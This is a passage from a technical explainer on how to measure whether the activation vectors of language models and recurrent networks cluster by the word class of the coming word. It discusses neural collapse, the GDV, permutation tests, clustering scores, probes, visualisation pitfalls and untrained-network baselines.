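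If an image classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making errors, all images with the same label end up with nearly the same vector, and the averages for different labels end up equally far apart. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. If the same thing happened in a language model, contexts followed by "dog" would be as far from those followed by "cake" as from those followed by "run". The contexts would therefore group by next word but not by word class.

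In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for signs of this in 230 small transformers trained on TinyStories. They labelled each context with the token that followed. With larger networks and longer training, contexts with the same label became less spread out relative to the distance between labels.

Wu and Papyan did not expect full collapse, partly because similar or identical contexts can continue differently. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only three quarters of those continue with a comma. Their measure also divides by an extra power of the distance between averages, so the score can fall just because all the vectors get longer.

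Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, asked whether categories can appear when every context has only one continuation. They trained transformers on three artificial languages. In one, the network has to predict the object that follows a subject and a verb. The object's category depends on the categories of the subject and the verb, and each sentence starts with a unique number so that no context is repeated.

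Early in training, contexts followed by different but related objects had similar vectors. This similarity weakened as training went on. Since the contexts shared no continuations, the similarity more likely came from likeness between the contexts themselves, because the network uses the same weights to process related inputs.

This helps explain how a network could group contexts it has seen only once. But the experiment tests categories within a single word class, since the next word is always an object. The networks were also trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their training text only a few times.

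Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that full collapse is impossible whenever the choice between words of the same class depends on context. If "dog" is likelier after "he fed the" and "cake" is likelier after "he ate the", the softmax formula requires different activation vectors for the two contexts. For a class of two words, Abrahao proves a minimum spread:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

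D is the average squared distance of the class's activation vectors from their centre, and q is the average probability of one of the two words, given that one of them comes next. I measures how much the context reveals about which word it will be, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two words' output vectors. The more the choice depends on context, the more the activation vectors must spread out. Abrahao conjectures a similar bound for larger classes.

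Abrahao then measured how much of the variation between contexts in the second-to-last layer of 14 language models is associated with the category of the next token. For most models, the share was only 4 to 12 percent. Between 79 and 91 percent was variation among contexts followed by the *same* token. A clustering algorithm formed the ten categories, but using parts of speech instead gave similar overall results. The averages for different classes can therefore differ clearly even when individual contexts overlap heavily.

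Abrahao also tracked the category share through training in Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots. The share peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps and then fell to 5 to 7 percent. This fits the idea that networks learn broad categories before details. But in four of the six model sizes the share later rose again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, which can't be explained by early categories simply fading away.

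### Is the result trivial?

If similar predictions lead to similar vectors, clusters by word class may show only that the network can predict. This is largely true of the output and the last hidden layer, where a cluster plot is weak evidence of anything beyond reasonably good predictions.

But the theory implies only that contexts with similar next-word distributions should group together. Whether those groups match word classes depends on the language. If someone shuffled the words of every English sentence, the probability of a noun would be nearly the same in every context. Even a network that predicted the shuffled text as well as possible would hardly group its contexts by the class of the next word.

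Ordinary English also has groups of contexts whose next words belong to different word classes. After "an", the next word almost always starts with a vowel sound, but it may be a noun ("apple"), an adjective ("old") or an adverb ("extremely").

The match with word classes is therefore something to discover about a language, and researchers can look for it without a network, as Chater and Conkey did. A network can add evidence that the pattern can be learned from limited text and extends to contexts the network has never seen.

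The match can't be perfect, because words of different classes can follow the same context. Suppose the next word after "the" is a noun with probability 0.7 and an adjective with probability 0.3, and that after "the old" these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If noun vectors average +1 and adjective vectors average −1, the best outputs are 0.4 after "the" and 0.8 after "the old".

Two contexts ending in "the" are then at distance 0, even if a noun follows one and an adjective follows the other. Both are at distance 0.4 from a context ending in "the old", including when the next word is a noun in each case. The contexts therefore group by their position in the noun phrase rather than by the class of the next word.

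A better network would use more of the sentence. "One of the" often leads to "most" or "best", while "she opened the" usually leads to a noun, so contexts ending in "the" would spread out between these two cases. Some would still be in the middle, where either class could follow.

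## Measuring the grouping, from text to score

If a language model predicts the next word well, its last layer must have some grouping, but this guarantees little about the earlier layers. Researchers have to measure the grouping to find out how strong it is and where it occurs. Before computing a score, they have to choose the text, the point at which to read the network, the layer and the labels, and each choice can create a grouping or hide one.

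### Choosing the activation vectors

The text should be new to the network. *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the GDV, measured class separation in networks trained to classify small photographs. In every layer, the classes were further apart for the training images than for new ones. Surendra and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on the last two chapters of the novel they used. For a large language model, which may have been trained on much of the public web, the safest choice is text written after its developers collected the training data.

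When a word consists of several tokens, a researcher must also choose which token's vector to read. After the first of the three tokens in "Trägheit", the model is predicting the second, so the vector there mostly concerns the rest of the same word. To study the next word, a researcher should read the vector at the last token of the current word, since the next word starts right after it.

Studies with other aims treat split words differently. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, averaged the vectors of all the pieces, while Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, took the first piece. Both studied BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides. In a next-word predictor, averaging would mix in predictions of the word's own ending,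 and taking only the first piece would leave out the rest of the word.

In many tokenizers the space belongs to the token that follows it, so even a word's last token doesn't show that the word is over. "Dog" may be followed by "s", a comma or a new word. The researcher needs to either give contexts followed by punctuation their own class or leave them out of the analysis. Surendra and colleagues deleted the punctuation from the text itself, which suits a network trained on text without punctuation but gives an ordinary language model unusual input.

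Measuring every layer is better than measuring only the last, but researchers may then be tempted to report only the highest-scoring layer. If a model has 40 layers, the highest score will probably look better than chance even when no layer groups contexts by class.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied how seven language models represent Reddit comments, using 27 emotion labels and "neutral". They ran most of their detailed analyses on the layer where clusters matched the labels best, though they repeated one of the main analyses on the final layer. They also chose the prompt and the reading position by how well clusters matched the labels, using one of the models. A stricter procedure makes such choices on one part of the text and measures the grouping on another.

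### Choosing the labels

A tagger should label the next word by class using its full sentence, including the words after it. The network has not processed those later words, but the label can't leak information about them to the network because it is never part of the network's input.

Immertreu and colleagues, whose network made only one prediction per word, instead gave each word its most frequent tag. They note that this merges different uses, such as the auxiliary "may" and the month "May" in lower-case text. With one vector per context, a researcher can label each use separately. After "Janet will", "back" should be labelled VERB, but a word list would probably label it ADV. A researcher who converts text to lower case should tag it first, particularly in German, where capital letters help a tagger find the nouns.

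Classes also differ in size, which can make poor results look good. Bei and colleagues labelled 5,088 words and phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A probe on BERT's vectors was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a probe on random vectors. A fairer comparison is with a program that always answers "others", which would be right 70 percent of the time because that was the share of items with that label. The researchers also reported the share of correct answers for each class, which averaged 83 percent for the BERT probe. Always answering "others" would average 20 percent.

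The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of contexts from each class and repeat the draw several times. Contexts are easier to balance than distinct words, because a class with few words, such as particles, can still provide many contexts if one of its words is very common. Nearly all of the class's contexts may then precede that one word, which needs a separate check.

The last decision is between the coming-word label and the expected-class label. The expected-class label removes the noise from unpredictable text but loses detail, because contexts with noun probabilities of 0.9 and 0.55 get the same label.

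A researcher can avoid this loss by keeping the full list of class probabilities for each context. A correlation across all pairs of contexts can then measure whether those with similar lists also have similar activation vectors. This suits contexts such as "the" and "the old", which both make a noun likely, but to different degrees. In the last layer, though, the correlation is partly built in, as it is for expected-class labels. The probabilities are also harder to obtain when the model predicts tokens rather than whole words, since the first piece of a word may fit several classes.

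### The generalized discrimination value

The GDV takes the labels as given and compares distances within classes with distances between them. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each unit, subtract its average over all contexts, divide by its standard deviation and halve the result.
2. Within each class, average the straight-line distances between all pairs of contexts. Then average over the classes to get W.
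3. For each pair of classes, average the distances from contexts in one to contexts in the other. Then average over the pairs of classes to get B.
4. Subtract B from W and divide by the square root of D, the number of units.

GDV = (W − B) / √D

Suppose a layer has a single unit, with activations of 0 and 2 in two contexts followed by nouns and 8 and 10 in two contexts followed by verbs. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √17, about 4.12. Step 1 therefore divides all distances by twice the standard deviation, about 8.25. Both within-class distances are 2, so W = 2 / 8.25 = 0.24. The between-class distances are 8, 10, 6 and 8, which average 8, so B = 8 / 8.25 = 0.97. With D = 1, the GDV is 0.24 − 0.97 = −0.73.

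If all noun contexts had one value and all verb contexts another, W would be 0 and the GDV would be −1. Schilling and colleagues give two less extreme examples with round clouds of points in a plane. The GDV was −0.72 when the centres were five standard deviations of a cloud apart along each axis, and −0.14 when they were one standard deviation apart. In their image-classification networks, the GDV levelled off at about −0.4 for handwritten digits.

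They present the GDV as comparable across layers of different widths and across different numbers and sizes of classes. For the value 0, which means no separation, this is correct. But the value for perfect separation changes. With L classes of equal size, the GDV can't be lower than

−√( L / (2(L − 1)) )

The GDV's limit is −1 for two equal classes and −0.75 for ten. Unequal class sizes lower the limit. If 90 percent of contexts share one value and 10 percent share another, the GDV is −1.67. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same set of classes in the same proportions.

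Unpredictable text also limits the score. In the simplified case from the previous section, half of the contexts had a noun probability of 0.9 and half had 0.2, with best outputs of 0.8 and −0.6. Those outputs have a GDV of −1 when labeled by expected class, but only −0.50 when labeled by the class of the coming word. A researcher can estimate this limit for real text by computing the GDV of the class probabilities.

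In wide layers, classes can be clearly separated even when the GDV is near 0. Suppose a layer has 768 units and two classes of equal size, and the class accounts for 10 percent of the variance of every unit. If the units otherwise vary independently, the GDV is about √0.45 − √0.55 = −0.07. Yet the class centres are about 18 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, so the classes don't overlap. The score is small because differences in all the other directions add to the distances both within and between classes.

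This may explain a puzzling result from Liu and Wu. They gave BERT 800 sentences with four grammatical patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". The best GDV in any layer was only about −0.072, although probes identified the pattern with more than 90 percent accuracy from layer 2 onwards. The weak GDV and the accurate probes are compatible, but the groups were probably less distinct than in the calculation because real units don't vary independently.

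Small differences in GDV between layers mean little, because random linear transformations can change the score without any learning. Schilling and colleagues applied such transformations to 10,000 artificial data sets, which had an average GDV of −0.115, and individual scores changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction. The GDV is therefore most useful for comparing the same layer and labels under two conditions.

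### Could the grouping be due to chance?

The four values in the example can form two pairs in three ways:

| First class | Second class | W | B | GDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 8, 10 | 0.24 | 0.97 | −0.73 |
| 0, 8 | 2, 10 | 0.97 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| 0, 10 | 2, 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | +0.36 |

The three scores average 0. This is true of any data, because each pair of contexts shares a class in the same number of possible labellings, so W and B have the same average over all of them.

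A *permutation test* compares the real labelling with these alternatives. The researcher shuffles the labels among the contexts, keeping the class sizes the same, and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, that score at least as low as the real one. Here it is one in three, so random labels would score as low a third of the time. With two pairs, the p-value can't be lower than this, however far apart the pairs are. With two classes of three contexts, it can fall to one in ten. With two classes of four, it can fall to one in 35, which is below the conventional limit of 0.05.

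Thousands of contexts can be labelled in too many ways to list, so researchers use a random sample of labellings. A researcher who picks the best layer for the real labels should also pick the best layer for each shuffled labelling, since otherwise the real labels have an unfair advantage.

A weak grouping can still produce a tiny p-value. Iyer and colleagues tested whether comments with related emotions, such as fear and nervousness, ended up in the same cluster more often than comments with unrelated emotions. With 10,000 shuffles they got p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. But related comments shared a cluster only 5 to 6 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for unrelated ones.

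A permutation test also can't show what causes the grouping. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 750 problems, each calling for one of three kinds of reasoning. A probe on the activation vectors identified the kind of reasoning every time, a permutation test gave p < 0.0002, and a plot showed three clean clusters. However, each kind came from a different collection of problems with its own style and format, so the probe could have been detecting those differences instead of the reasoning.

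When the researchers removed the information in the vectors about the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that format explained the whole separation, which goes too far. The collection and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, so removing information about one also removed information about the other, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

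Shuffling word-class labels likewise breaks their link with the next word's class, but also with the current word and anything else that varies with that class. A low p-value only shows that at least one of these is related to the activation vectors.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Researchers can instead group the vectors without using labels, then compare the groups with word classes. The most common method, *k-means*, starts with k points as provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Hierarchical clustering, which Elman used, builds a tree that the researcher can cut into any number of groups.

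The result of k-means depends on the number of clusters and the starting centres. Immertreu and colleagues reduced this dependence by running it 240 times with between 3 and 97 clusters. They recorded how often each pair of words was in the same cluster and built their final groups from these frequencies.

Several scores compare clusters with labels:

- *Purity* is the share of items that belong to the largest class in their cluster.
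- *Normalized mutual information* (NMI) measures how much the cluster reveals about the class, relative to the average uncertainty about each. The *V-measure* combines two questions, whether each cluster has only one class and whether each class has only one cluster. With equal weight for both, it gives the same number as this form of NMI.
- *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) also subtracts the amount expected by chance.
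- The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) considers every pair of items and checks whether the clusters and the labels agree on keeping the pair together. It also corrects for chance.

Suppose the next word is a noun in six contexts and a verb in six others. One clustering has two groups, each with five contexts of one class and one of the other. Another clustering puts every context in its own group, which is useless.

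| Clustering | Purity | NMI or V-measure | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, five to one | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Twelve groups of one | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

Purity and NMI both give the useless clustering the higher score. When Immertreu and colleagues split 600 nouns, verbs and adjectives into 30 groups, 12 of the groups had a purity of 1, but the ARI was far below its peak, which came at three groups. For their 13 classes, the ARI from k-means was highest with 14 clusters, while NMI was highest with 62. The researchers recognize the problem and consider the ARI the most reliable of their scores for comparing different numbers of clusters.

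The vectors can form distinct clusters even when the ARI is low. The *silhouette* measures how distinct the clusters are without using labels. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other items in its cluster and b its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all items. It is 1 for perfectly tight clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the example with 0, 2, 8 and 10, it is about 0.75.

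Iyer and colleagues found that the silhouette was highest with two clusters in all seven models, which roughly separated positive from negative emotions. The clusters matched the 28 labels poorly, with a best AMI of 0.17 to 0.21 depending on the model. Activation vectors in a language model might likewise group most clearly by topic or position in the sentence, with word class as a weaker pattern inside those groups. Researchers can also compute the silhouette using word-class labels instead of clusters, and it then measures much the same thing as the GDV.

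### Neighbours and probes

The GDV and the silhouette both assume that each class occupies one region. Noun contexts might instead form one group after "the" and another after "of", with verb contexts in between. *Nearest-neighbour agreement* allows for this because it measures only how often a context's closest neighbours share its label. Its weakness is that the closest neighbour is often another occurrence of the same phrase.

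A *linear probe* learns a weight for each unit and class, adds up the weighted activations for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. It can ignore directions unrelated to word class, so it is sensitive, but it can also succeed where there are no clusters.

For example, 40 contexts might lie on an evenly spaced grid with four rows and ten columns, where the next word is a noun in the upper two rows and a verb in the lower two. A straight line between the second and third rows separates the classes perfectly, although the grid has no extra gap there. K-means with two clusters splits the grid into left and right halves, because the grid is wider than it is tall, and each half has equal numbers of nouns and verbs.

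The table compares this grid with the four values used above and with a row of separate groups. In that row, the nouns are at 0, 1, 20 and 21, and the verbs are at 10, 11, 30 and 31.

| Arrangement | GDV | ARI, two k-means clusters | Nearest neighbours with the same label | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | −0.73 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating groups | −0.06 | −0.17 | 100% | 75% |
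| Even grid | −0.30 | −0.03 | about 85% | 100% |

No single score identifies all three arrangements. The even grid has a clearly negative GDV, so a good GDV doesn't prove that there is empty space between the classes.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses image classifiers to make the same point about probes. A probe can divide evenly spread data because it is trained with labels, while a method that looks for dense regions finds clusters only if sparse regions separate them. Probe accuracy also levels off at its maximum, so it can't distinguish the layers after that point.

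In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) used probes that separated ordinary language from arithmetic with 100 percent accuracy in every layer of Gemma-2 after the input layer. The probes also separated two kinds of language and two kinds of arithmetic perfectly. Accuracy therefore couldn't show which groups were further apart, so the researchers used the GDV to measure that.

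Testing on new contexts is even more important for probes than for the other methods, because a linear probe on 768 units can usually fit any labelling of 500 contexts perfectly, including a random one. Researchers can also check how much a probe memorizes by training it on random pseudo-classes.

The contrast between probes and clusters is common in real data. Bei and colleagues' probe reached 94 percent accuracy, but when they ran k-means with 12 clusters, leaving out the "others" class, the ARI was only 0.081. "Character" words made up 78 percent of the remaining items and dominated 11 of the 12 clusters. The silhouette of 0.381 suggests that the vectors did form groups, but these groups mostly separated "character" words from each other.

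### When a few units dominate

Distances can also mislead because units differ greatly in scale. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four transformers with 768 units per layer and found that one to five units often dominated the similarity between vectors. In the last layer of XLNet, one unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

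In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing three units changed the distances between vectors so much that the new distances accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variation in the old ones. Yet in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant units to zero barely changed the models' predictions. These units often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text. A cluster analysis of the raw vectors could therefore group them mainly by punctuation and position, even if the model's predictions depended on much more.

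Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each unit by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities between vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. The GDV includes this step, but the researcher has to add it for k-means, the silhouette and nearest-neighbour agreement.

Standardizing gives every unit equal weight, even those that hardly vary, so it can change the clusters. In the grid of 40 contexts, it makes the rows count for slightly more than the columns. K-means with two clusters then splits the grid between the second and third rows, and the ARI rises from about 0 to 1. A result that appears both with and without standardizing deserves more trust than one that appears only one way.

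### What a plot can and can't show

A cluster plot squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two, and the three common methods lose different things.

| Method | What it tries to keep | Main choices | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional scaling (MDS) | All distances, as closely as possible | The measure of distance and the starting positions | Classes that differ slightly in many units may look mixed |
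| t-SNE | Each point's close neighbours | Perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count | The size of groups and the gaps between them mean little |
| UMAP | A network of links between close neighbours | The number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots | The settings partly determine how tight the groups look |

Surendra and colleagues chose MDS over t-SNE because t-SNE depends on its settings and can scramble the overall arrangement of the points. That criticism is fair, and Schilling and colleagues had made a similar one. But Surendra and colleagues also state that MDS preserves all distances between the points, which is generally impossible on a flat page. Three points can be equally far from each other, as the corners of a triangle, but a fourth point at that distance from all three would have to lie above or below the page.

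This limitation can hide real groups in a wide layer. In the calculation with 768 units, distances between classes were only about 10 percent larger than distances within them, although the classes didn't overlap. Points that are nearly equally far apart tend to form a round cloud in an MDS plot, so a difference this small is hard to see. The mixed colours in layer 1 of the German network are therefore weak evidence that the layer had no grouping.

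*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) describes a similar case. Earlier researchers had found that a language model's vectors for different tasks formed separate clusters in t-SNE plots. The paper's own projection didn't show these clusters clearly, but a linear probe identified the tasks with more than 98 percent accuracy.

t-SNE and UMAP plots can also show clumps in data that has none, because both methods pull close neighbours together. Immertreu and colleagues set UMAP to use 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, and a larger minimum would have spread out the dots within each group. It helps to draw the plot with several settings and random starts, and to trust only the groups that appear every time.

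The choice of which data to leave out also matters. Bei and colleagues omitted the "others" class, which made up 70 percent of the data, from their plots so that it wouldn't cover the other classes. They reported a "trustworthiness" of 0.948 for their UMAP plot, close to the maximum of 1. This score measures whether neighbours in the plot were also neighbours in the original space, so it doesn't show that the gaps between groups are real. A plot made by principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions with the most variation, captured only 13.7 percent of the total variation.

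## Comparing with untrained networks and plain word counts

A network's design can create groups before training, and a language's word order can create them without any network. A good score on new text, even with a tiny p-value, therefore doesn't show that training produced the grouping. Researchers can test both possibilities by repeating the measurement on the same network with random starting weights (the *untrained baseline*) and on tables of word counts.

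### Averages can form classes on their own

A footnote to Elman's paper gives Tony Plate's warning that words of the same class will have similar average activation vectors even if a recurrent network has learned nothing. Each vector in such a network depends on the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words.

A simplified untrained network shows the effect. Suppose every word has a random code of length 1, and all the codes are at right angles to each other. The activation vector is the current word's code plus half the previous word's code. In Elman's language, "think" and "sleep" follow the four nouns for humans, while "cookie" always follows "eat".

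| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| "think" after "woman" and "sleep" after "man" | 1.58 |
| "think" after "woman" and "cookie" after "eat" | 1.58 |
| Average for "think" and average for "sleep" | 1.41 |
| Average for "think" and average for "cookie" | 1.52 |

The individual vectors give no hint that "think" and "sleep" belong together. The averages do, because the same four nouns contribute to both.

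In a footnote, Plate recommends clustering the individual occurrences and checking that each is closer to other occurrences of the same word than to occurrences of other words. Elman's trained network passed this test, but the untrained network in the example also passes it for "think", "sleep" and "cookie". Two occurrences of "think" after different nouns are 0.71 apart, while every occurrence of "sleep" or "cookie" is at least 1.41 from both.

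Elman's other finding, that the upper part of the tree stayed the same, is better evidence because it shows that the noun and verb branches didn't depend on averaging the vectors beforehand. But many clustering algorithms also do some averaging. Once all occurrences of "think" are in one branch, such an algorithm may compare that branch with others by the average distance between their members. In the example, this average is 1.54 to "sleep" and 1.58 to "cookie", so the algorithm would still join the two verbs first. Running the same analysis on the untrained network would have shown whether the branches appear without training, but Elman ran it only on the trained network.

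The test with the invented word "zog" has the same weakness. Elman's input code had two spare digits that were always 0 during training. Training doesn't adjust weights attached to an input of 0, so if "zog" used one of these digits, that digit's weights still had their random starting values. In that case, "zog" took the place of "man" only because the same words came before it.

### Clusters in random networks

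The 1988 study by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland included a cluster diagram from before training, and its vectors grouped by the most recent symbol. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) showed how closely such groups can match a grammar.

Kolen used the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for letter strings that psychologists had used in experiments on unconscious learning. At any point in a string, the grammar is in one of a few states, and the state determines which letters may come next. Kolen built a recurrent network with two hidden units and random weights, left it untrained, and fed it all valid strings of up to eight letters.

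The vectors formed groups of strings that shared their last two letters, which determine the state in this grammar. The random network had therefore grouped strings by what could come next, a pattern researchers look for as evidence of learning. Kolen found similar groups in a second type of recurrent network, where each letter changes the hidden values differently.

Kolen concluded that cluster analysis gives no useful insight into how recurrent networks perform a task, and suggested that training mainly adjusts how the output layer uses groups that already exist. The experiment is better evidence that groups can exist before training than that cluster analysis is uninformative. Its grammar required only two letters of memory, so a network had little to gain from rearranging its groups.

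Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, compared networks before and after training on artificial languages with nested sentences. They used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of units that best separate labelled groups. Like a linear probe, it can separate groups that don't form compact clusters. They found that the networks already had some useful organization before training, which they called *architectural bias*.

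### Why an untrained recurrent network groups by recent words

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained where this bias comes from. When the network reads a word w, it turns its old activation vector x into a new one, f_w(x). If the starting weights are small enough, reading the same word always brings two vectors closer together:

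‖f_w(x) − f_w(y)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − y‖, with C below 1

Suppose two contexts begin differently but end in the same k words. Before the shared words, their vectors can be at most as far apart as the diameter of the whole space. Each shared word multiplies this limit by C, so afterwards

distance ≤ Cᵏ · diameter

For C = 0.3, each shared word multiplies the limit by 0.3, so it is 30 percent of the diameter after one shared word, 9 percent after two and 2.7 percent after three. The diameter is √N for N units with values between 0 and 1. In a layer of 16 units, the diameter is 4, so two contexts with the same last three words can be at most about 0.11 apart.

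C depends on the recurrent weights, the table U in the formula for the simple recurrent network. The logistic function, which keeps each unit between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25, so C is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which U can stretch a difference between two vectors. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. For random tables of that kind, the largest stretch is typically about 2.2, so C is at most about 0.55. With 150 units and the same range of weights, the largest stretch would be about 7, and C could exceed 1. The guarantee would then fail, although distances may still shrink in practice. A wider layer needs smaller starting weights for the guarantee to hold.

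The argument shows only that contexts with the same ending lie close together. To form visible groups, contexts with different endings must also lie apart. Kolen points out that this happens once different inputs send the network into regions that don't overlap.

In ordinary text, recent words are good evidence of the next word's class. For example, verbs rarely follow "the", and nouns rarely follow "she will". An untrained network that groups contexts by their last words will therefore also group them, to some extent, by the class of the next word.

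The size of this effect depends on how many different words precede each class. Suppose nouns always follow "the" or "a", verbs always follow "will" or "must", all four words are equally common, and the untrained network represents them as random points that are all equally far apart. The GDV is then −0.41, although the network has learned nothing about nouns or verbs. With ten equally common words before each class, it is only −0.07. In real text, a few very common words such as "the" precede a large share of nouns, so the untrained network's GDV may be well below 0.

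In the untrained network, the points for "the", "a" and "will" are equally far apart. A network that has learned what these words predict can bring "the" and "a" together, and in this example the GDV could fall to −1.

This comparison matters especially for the German novel study, because its network received spaCy vectors instead of arbitrary codes. The articles "der" and "ein" may already have similar input vectors, and if so, even random weights would tend to keep their activations close together.

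### How much training adds

Tiňo and colleagues also tested whether the groups in an untrained network are useful for prediction. They ran a sequence through the network, divided its activation vectors into up to 300 regions with k-means, and counted which symbol came next in each region. They then used these counts to predict the next symbol in new data. The network's weights stayed random, so the only learning was in the counts.

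The comparison model was a *variable memory length Markov model*, which predicts from counts of recent symbols. It starts with the last symbol and adds earlier symbols one at a time, only when doing so changes the prediction enough. In English, it might use just "the" in some places and "one of the" in others.

One sequence recorded changes in a laser's intensity, coded as four symbols. The other consisted of strings from an artificial language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, with 3 in place of 1 and 4 in place of 2, as in "1243". Predicting the second half requires remembering the whole first half. The score is the average penalty for the actual next symbol, scaled so that perfect prediction scores 0 and assigning equal probability to all four symbols scores 1.

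| Basis of the prediction | Laser | Mirrored strings |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of recent symbols, variable length | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Regions of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Regions of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| The trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The network scores are averages over ten runs. For the laser, the untrained network's regions already predicted slightly better than the count model, and training improved their predictions only a little. For the mirrored strings, the best possible score was 0.477. Training reduced the gap between the regions' score and this best score from about 0.20 to about 0.03.

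Training rearranged the hidden vectors when the task required more memory than the random network had. The evidence is that the trained network's regions predict better than the untrained network's. They would not if training had only changed how the output layer uses existing groups.

Predicting the next word in English can require similar distinctions. "She opened" and "the book that she opened" end in the same two words, but a determiner is likely after the first and a verb such as "was" after the second. An untrained recurrent network would place these contexts close together, although separating them would help a trained network predict the next word.

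Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the clustering assumption on a larger scale in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) on 59 regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The machine's state sums up everything in the string so far that matters for what follows, so they could label every hidden vector with the correct state.

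In some of these languages, whether a string is valid depends on more than its last few symbols. In Tomita 5, for example, a string is valid if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The last few symbols don't show whether these totals are even, so an untrained network that groups strings by their endings can't group them by state.

The main analysis covered 1,350 networks that were at least 80 percent accurate. Logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, separated the states perfectly in 91 percent of them. K-means did so in 58 percent when it had eight times as many clusters as the machine had states. It generally needed at least four times as many clusters as states to do well, which suggests that the networks had several separate groups for the same state. A language model would show a similar pattern if contexts ending in "the" and contexts ending in "a" formed separate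 groups, even though nouns followed both.

Muškardin and colleagues also followed some networks through training and measured how mixed the states were within each cluster. The mixing decreased as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. The clusters therefore matched the task better as the networks learned, whatever grouping the random weights had provided.

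The published version, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), adds context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting. Clusters matched the correct states much less well in these languages, and the researchers concluded that clustering is unreliable for networks that process natural language. A language with unlimited nesting has infinitely many states, so any fixed set of clusters must merge some of them. This is less of a problem for word classes, because sorting contexts by the class of the next word requires only a dozen or so groups, and many states can share one.

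### What an untrained transformer does instead

The shrinking argument doesn't apply to transformers, because they don't pass a single memory vector from word to word. Their starting weights produce a different pattern.

An untrained transformer gives each token a random vector, and many designs add another vector for its position. The attention scores are close to 0, so softmax gives nearly equal weight to every token so far. Attention then adds a randomly transformed average of these tokens' vectors. The feedforward layer in each block applies a random function that tends to keep similar vectors similar.

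Contexts that end in the same word will thus resemble each other, as they do in a recurrent network. But the word just before the current one has about as much influence as a word 40 positions earlier, and swapping two earlier words hardly changes the average. An untrained transformer therefore has no built-in tendency to group contexts by their last two or three words.

In a long text, the average also changes little from one word to the next, so contexts from the same passage may be slightly closer together than contexts from different passages, regardless of which word comes next. Drawing contexts from many different texts reduces this effect.

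Each block of an untrained model adds the output of its random weights to the vector, so how strongly the vector reflects the current word depends on the layer and the scale of the starting weights. A researcher should therefore compare each trained layer with the same layer of the untrained model, and use more than one random start because the score will vary between starts.

A transformer could easily beat the untrained baseline by learning only which words follow each pair of words, so comparing it with word counts is a stricter test.

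### Counting words without a network

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly describe the training text and reveal little about the network. The argument rested on work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had collected a large body of English from online discussion groups. They counted which words appeared near each common word, then clustered the counts. The resulting groups closely resembled Elman's and were sometimes better. Chater and Conkey had found a similar result for Elman's artificial language, using trees built from word statistics.

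Finch and Chater's vectors describe words, and their counts include the words on both sides. A network that is about to predict the next word has seen only one side. A fair baseline for activation vectors must therefore give a vector to each context, using only the words up to that point:

1. In the training text, count how often each vocabulary word follows each single word (*bigram* counts) and each pair of words (*trigram* counts).
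2. For every context in the test text, look up the counts for its last word or last two words, and convert them to probabilities.
3. Treat this list of probabilities as the context's vector, and score it with the same labels and the same measure as the activation vectors.

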